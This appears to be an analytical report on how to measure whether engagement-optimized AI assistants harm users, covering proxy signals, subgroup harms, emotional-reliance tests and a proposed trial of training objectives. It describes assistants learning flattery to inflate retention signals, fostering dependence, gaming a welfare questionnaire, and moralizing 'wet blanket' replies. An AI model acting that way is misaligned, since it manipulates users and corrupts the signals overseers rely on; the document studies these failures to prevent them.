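People can use a product more than they want to and still be better off with it overall. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for American social media users. Yet they cite estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to those users. Paying people to cut down improved their overall well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, and had no significant effect on happiness, depression or anxiety.

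These figures don't transfer directly to assistants. The researchers recruited people through Facebook ads early in the pandemic and guided them through setting limits, which probably increased the effect. People also use assistants for work, where a session may run longer than expected because a spreadsheet is difficult. But the experiment would be easy to copy. A company could offer a random half of its users next-day limits on, say, personal conversations but not on coding, then compare how much each half used the assistant.

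The comparison would have to include everyone offered the limits, because few people turn on optional controls, even when many would accept them. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, cite an internal Meta document about hiding like counts. It reports that 0.72% of people turned the feature on when it was optional, while 35% kept it when it was on by default. Low use of a break reminder in a settings menu is therefore weak evidence that people don't want breaks.

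### Asking people what they want

A more direct approach is to ask people whether they value what they are getting. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives a different answer from observing people's behavior. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

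Twitter's algorithm chose tweets by predicting reactions such as replying or lingering, and the company's tests had found that it increased time on the site. Users preferred its choices to a chronological list by only 0.06 standard deviations. But for political tweets, they preferred the chronological list by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm also selected tweets that expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and made readers feel worse about their political opponents.

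Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets each user most wanted. These tweets expressed less anger and less hostility between political camps. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on opponents remained about as common. People's considered wishes can therefore favour one-sidedness too. An assistant trained on users' answers to "do you want more replies like this?" might stop wasting their time but still agree with them too much.

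The simulation was limited to a pool of about twenty tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement, and the study covered one moment rather than months of use. The study is good evidence that engagement and stated preference can diverge, but it doesn't show that following stated preference improves people's lives.

There is little public evidence that using predicted survey answers brings users back. Cunningham and colleagues summarize a workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms. Several of these platforms had found that at least one model for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention, although other surveys did not. Cunningham and colleagues list this approach as a way to raise retention but know of no clear public evidence for it. Companies with disappointing results also had less reason to share them.

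Predictions of survey answers are also noisy. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. The wording of the question matters too. When asked whether a post was worth their time, people tended to give it four or five out of five, so their answers barely distinguished good posts from excellent ones.

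The timing of a user survey may matter as much as its questions. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps seeking reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be true at first, and it comforts the user each time they ask. The user would give a high rating that evening, but six weeks later they may wish they had seen the situation sooner.

Regret is also an imperfect measure, because good advice sometimes turns out badly. A person may regret a sensible job change because the new employer went bankrupt. Comparing two randomly assigned groups mostly solves this problem, because bad luck should be equally common in both. The company must also survey people who have stopped using the assistant. Otherwise, the assistant's regret score would improve if everyone it had advised badly left.

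### When a quick signal predicts a slow outcome

No company can wait six months before every release, so it needs quick signals. Let ΔS be the effect of a change on a quick signal, such as day-7 retention, and ΔY its effect on the outcome that matters, such as well-being after six months. Then

ΔY = bΔS + d

where b is how much the outcome changes for each point of change in the signal, and d is any effect on the outcome that bypasses the signal. The signal is a valid proxy for a given kind of change when b is known and stays the same, and d is close to zero.

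Suppose each extra percentage point of retention improves well-being by 0.01 standard deviations, because people get more good advice. Faster replies raise retention by two points and do nothing else, so well-being should rise by 0.02. Flattery also raises retention by two points, but it causes quarrels that lower well-being by 0.05, for a net loss of 0.03. Someone who measured only retention would predict a gain of 0.02 in both cases.

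To estimate b and see how much d varies, a company needs a set of past experiments that measured both the signal and the outcome. Google built its quick predictor of ads blindness from long experiments of this kind. A company can't estimate b from a correlation between users' return rates and their well-being, because people who feel better may have more energy to return.

The length of a test can even reverse the sign of b. Facebook kept a random group of users on a feed with fewer penalties for clickbait and other poor content. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months. Platforms typically run launch tests for one or two weeks, which in both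 cases would have favoured the version that lowered long-term use. Both experiments measured activity, so they don't show whether long-term use is a good proxy for welfare.

Slingshot checked its predictor of return visits against live experiments (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*). The check helps in choosing which versions to test, but its outcome was retention, so it does not estimate b for depression or loneliness.

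Even a proxy that passes such a check can fail once a company optimizes it. Suppose replies vary in usefulness U and flattery F, which are independent and each have standard deviation 1. The proxy is a quick signal, U + F, and the effect on welfare is U − 0.5F. If an assistant drafts several replies and sends the one with the highest signal, half of each point gained in the signal comes from usefulness and half from flattery, so welfare rises by 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

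Now suppose that training makes flattery vary three times as much, because a model can add praise more easily than it can learn more about tax law. Flattery's variance is now nine times that of usefulness, so flattery accounts for nine tenths of each point gained in the signal. Each point therefore changes welfare by 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.35. The formula for welfare hasn't changed, but the proxy fails because most of the rise in the signal now comes from flattery.

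Slingshot's simulations also show that correlation with the outcome isn't enough reason to choose a signal. Zhu and colleagues tested a score made of 17 signals chosen because they correlated with later returns. It raised predicted retention by 1.41 percentage points, no more than rewarding agreement alone. They warn that a reward that is safe for choosing among drafts can be unsafe for training, because training gives a model more freedom to change.

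A company can reduce this risk by keeping some measures out of both training and release decisions. Unassisted performance and delayed interviews are good candidates because they are hard to influence through conversation style. The company should also repeat the long experiments after a large change to the model, since b may have changed too.

### Averages that hide the people harmed

Suppose a new version improves well-being by 0.10 points for 98% of users and lowers it by 2 points for the other 2%. The average change is

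0.98 × 0.10 − 0.02 × 2 = 0.098 − 0.040 = +0.058

so the version looks beneficial. With 100 million users, two million would be much worse off. More generally, if a share p loses l points and everyone else gains g, the average rises as long as

p < g / (g + l)

Here that is 0.10/2.10, or about 4.8%. The harm could spread to more than twice as many people before the average turned negative.

A trial large enough to detect the average benefit can be too small to detect the harm. Suppose that changes in well-being unrelated to the assistant have a standard deviation of 1 point. About 4,900 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the average gain of 0.058 points. Some people's well-being would fall by 2 points or more under any version, so the harm would appear only as a rise in their share from 2.3% to 2.8%. Detecting that rise would take about 17,000 people per group.

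If the company can identify the vulnerable 2% beforehand, a loss among them is much easier to detect. A group of 4,900 would contain 98 of them, and a loss of 2 points among 98 people would be obvious. Researchers should record likely risk factors at the start, such as having nobody to confide in or a history of psychosis, and report results separately for people who have them. They need to choose these subgroups before seeing the data, because testing twenty unharmed subgroups at the usual 5% threshold would produce one false alarm on average.

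Reporting the worst outcomes is still necessary to catch harms that nobody anticipated. A company could report the share of users in each group who got worse by a set amount, along with hospital admissions and other serious events. A trial never observes the same person with both versions, so these figures can show that more people got worse in one group, but not which of them the assistant harmed.

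Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to social media ranking typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. They add that an average change of 1% may reflect a 10% change among a tenth of users. YouTube adjusted its recommender to reduce unhealthy viewing among the 5% of people most exposed to it, rather than to lower the average.

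For assistants, the affected share may be smaller still. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users at the time, but a random sample of 10,000 would include only about 15 of them. A trial would have to recruit extra people from this group to study them.

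Such percentages also depend on whether a company counts people or conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude* reports emotional attachment in one conversation in 1,200, and reliance and dependency in one in 2,500. If each person had ten conversations a week, and each sign of attachment came from a different person, one conversation in 1,200 would mean one user in 120, so comparing Anthropic's figure directly with OpenAI's share of users would be misleading.

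### Current tests of emotional reliance

OpenAI introduced a test of emotional reliance in October 2025. It checks whether replies break the company's rules against encouraging unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the share of replies that complied rose from 50.7% for the August version of its default model to 97.6% for the October version. By November, OpenAI had made the test part of its standard pre-release safety checks.

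The later tests use simulated users who respond to what the model writes, so a conversation can gradually go wrong. OpenAI counts every reply, not just the last one. It also publishes a test based on stricter rules for users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, gives these results:

| ChatGPT model | Compliant replies to simulated users | Under-18 test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.5% | 92.7% |
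| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.8% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 98.9% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 96.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 96.5% | 92.7% |

The share of replies that broke the rules rose from 1.1% for the June update to 3.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol in August. OpenAI considers the two models largely comparable on this test and saw no increase in such replies when it tried the new model on live users. The difference could be noise, but small percentages per reply add up over a conversation. If breaches were independent, the chance of at least one in a 20-reply conversation would be 20% at the June rate and 55% at the August rate, though breaches probably cluster in fewer conversations. OpenAI builds the test from difficult cases, so neither rate estimates how often breaches happen in ordinary use.

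In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, including emotional reliance. It also said that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age.

According to ThePrint, Anthropic's standard is that when people seek guidance, Claude should not foster more dependence than they want. This makes the user's own wishes the reference point, as in the experiment with screen-time limits. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reported results on user well-being similar to those of earlier models. Sycophancy was markedly lower than in Sonnet 4.6, but excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing replies, which Anthropic calls "wet blanket" replies, had become slightly more common, an increase that a test for flattery alone would have missed.

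The results depend heavily on what counts as a failure. OpenAI's models nearly always pass OpenAI's own test, but in MIT Media Lab's benchmark, ten models, including one from the GPT-5.6 family, almost always solicited further engagement. A friendly "want to talk more about it?" can count as a failure in the MIT benchmark without breaking OpenAI's rules.

All of these tests measure what a model writes rather than how it affects the person reading it. Someone could ask an assistant to make all their decisions for two years and lose the confidence to make any alone, even if every reply was polite, accurate and within the rules. Detecting that would take a trial that follows people over time.

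### A trial of three training objectives

A company with a few million users could run such a trial within a year. It would train three copies of one model, changing only the reward and keeping the same method, amount of computing, and limit on how far each copy could drift from the original. Each copy would go to a separate group of users, and a fourth group would keep the current version.

The **retention-only** copy would learn to maximize the predicted probability that a user returns at least once between days 31 and 60. This window is late enough for some people to have tired of flattery, and the objective doesn't include how many minutes they spend with the assistant.

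The **constrained-retention** copy would have the same goal, with limits on harm:

maximize R subject to Hⱼ ≤ Lⱼ for every j

Here R is the predicted return rate, each Hⱼ is a harm such as sycophancy, regret or use beyond intention, and each Lⱼ is its level in the current assistant. During training, exceeding a limit would reduce the model's reward, and the penalty would increase until the violation stopped. Anderson and colleagues similarly propose setting explicit bounds on failures such as manipulation and unjustified agreement.

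The **welfare-based** copy would be rewarded according to what people are predicted to report weeks after a conversation, such as less regret or progress toward a goal they had chosen, regardless of whether they return. The company would first have to collect these answers from volunteers, because ordinary logs don't contain them. Anderson and colleagues want such follow-ups to be opt-in and to collect as little as possible, which protects privacy but makes the sample less typical.

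The trial should last at least six months. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in well-being between two versions takes about 6,300 complete answers per group. If 60% of people answered, each group would need 10,500 people, or 42,000 in total. Each group should include at least 1,000 people who are lonely or distressed at the start, enough to detect a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations among them. The researchers would survey everyone they had assigned, including people who had stopped using the assistant, and pay everyone the same amount for answering.

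They would judge the copies on life satisfaction (measured on a standard scale), contact with other people, and performance on writing or planning tasks without the assistant. None of the copies would have trained on these outcomes, because a welfare-based copy trained on the questionnaire used to judge it might have learned only to influence the answers.

After the six-month survey, the researchers could pay 1,600 people in each group to go two weeks without any AI assistant, and another 1,600 to go without one for a day. At the rates Zhao and colleagues paid, this would cost about $550,000. Paying all 42,000 participants $20 for the surveys would add $840,000, bringing the total to about $1.4 million before staff and computing.

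Retention-only training could harm people, which is why Slingshot did not try it on Ash's users. The company should test all four versions on simulated users first and apply the same safety filter to each. It should exclude minors and people in crisis, and give an independent board the power to stop any group early. The filter would make the retention-only version safer, so the trial might underestimate the danger of rewarding retention without safeguards, but it would still test a version that a real company might release.

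If people return because an assistant is useful, the retention-only copy should improve life satisfaction and unassisted performance about as much as the welfare-based one. If the retention-only copy creates dependence, it should have the highest return rate after six months but worse results on the other outcomes, especially among people who were lonely at the start. Its users should also benefit most from the two weeks without AI.

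The constrained copy would show how much retention a company has to give up to avoid these harms. Slingshot's simulations suggest that a company could lose a noticeable amount of retention by ignoring it altogether. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded only signs of therapeutic progress, users reported more insights but also more negative feelings, and predicted returns rose by 0.58 percentage points, less than half the increase from the mixture that Slingshot chose. If the constrained copy kept most of the retention gain without the harm, a company would have little commercial reason to prefer the retention-only version.
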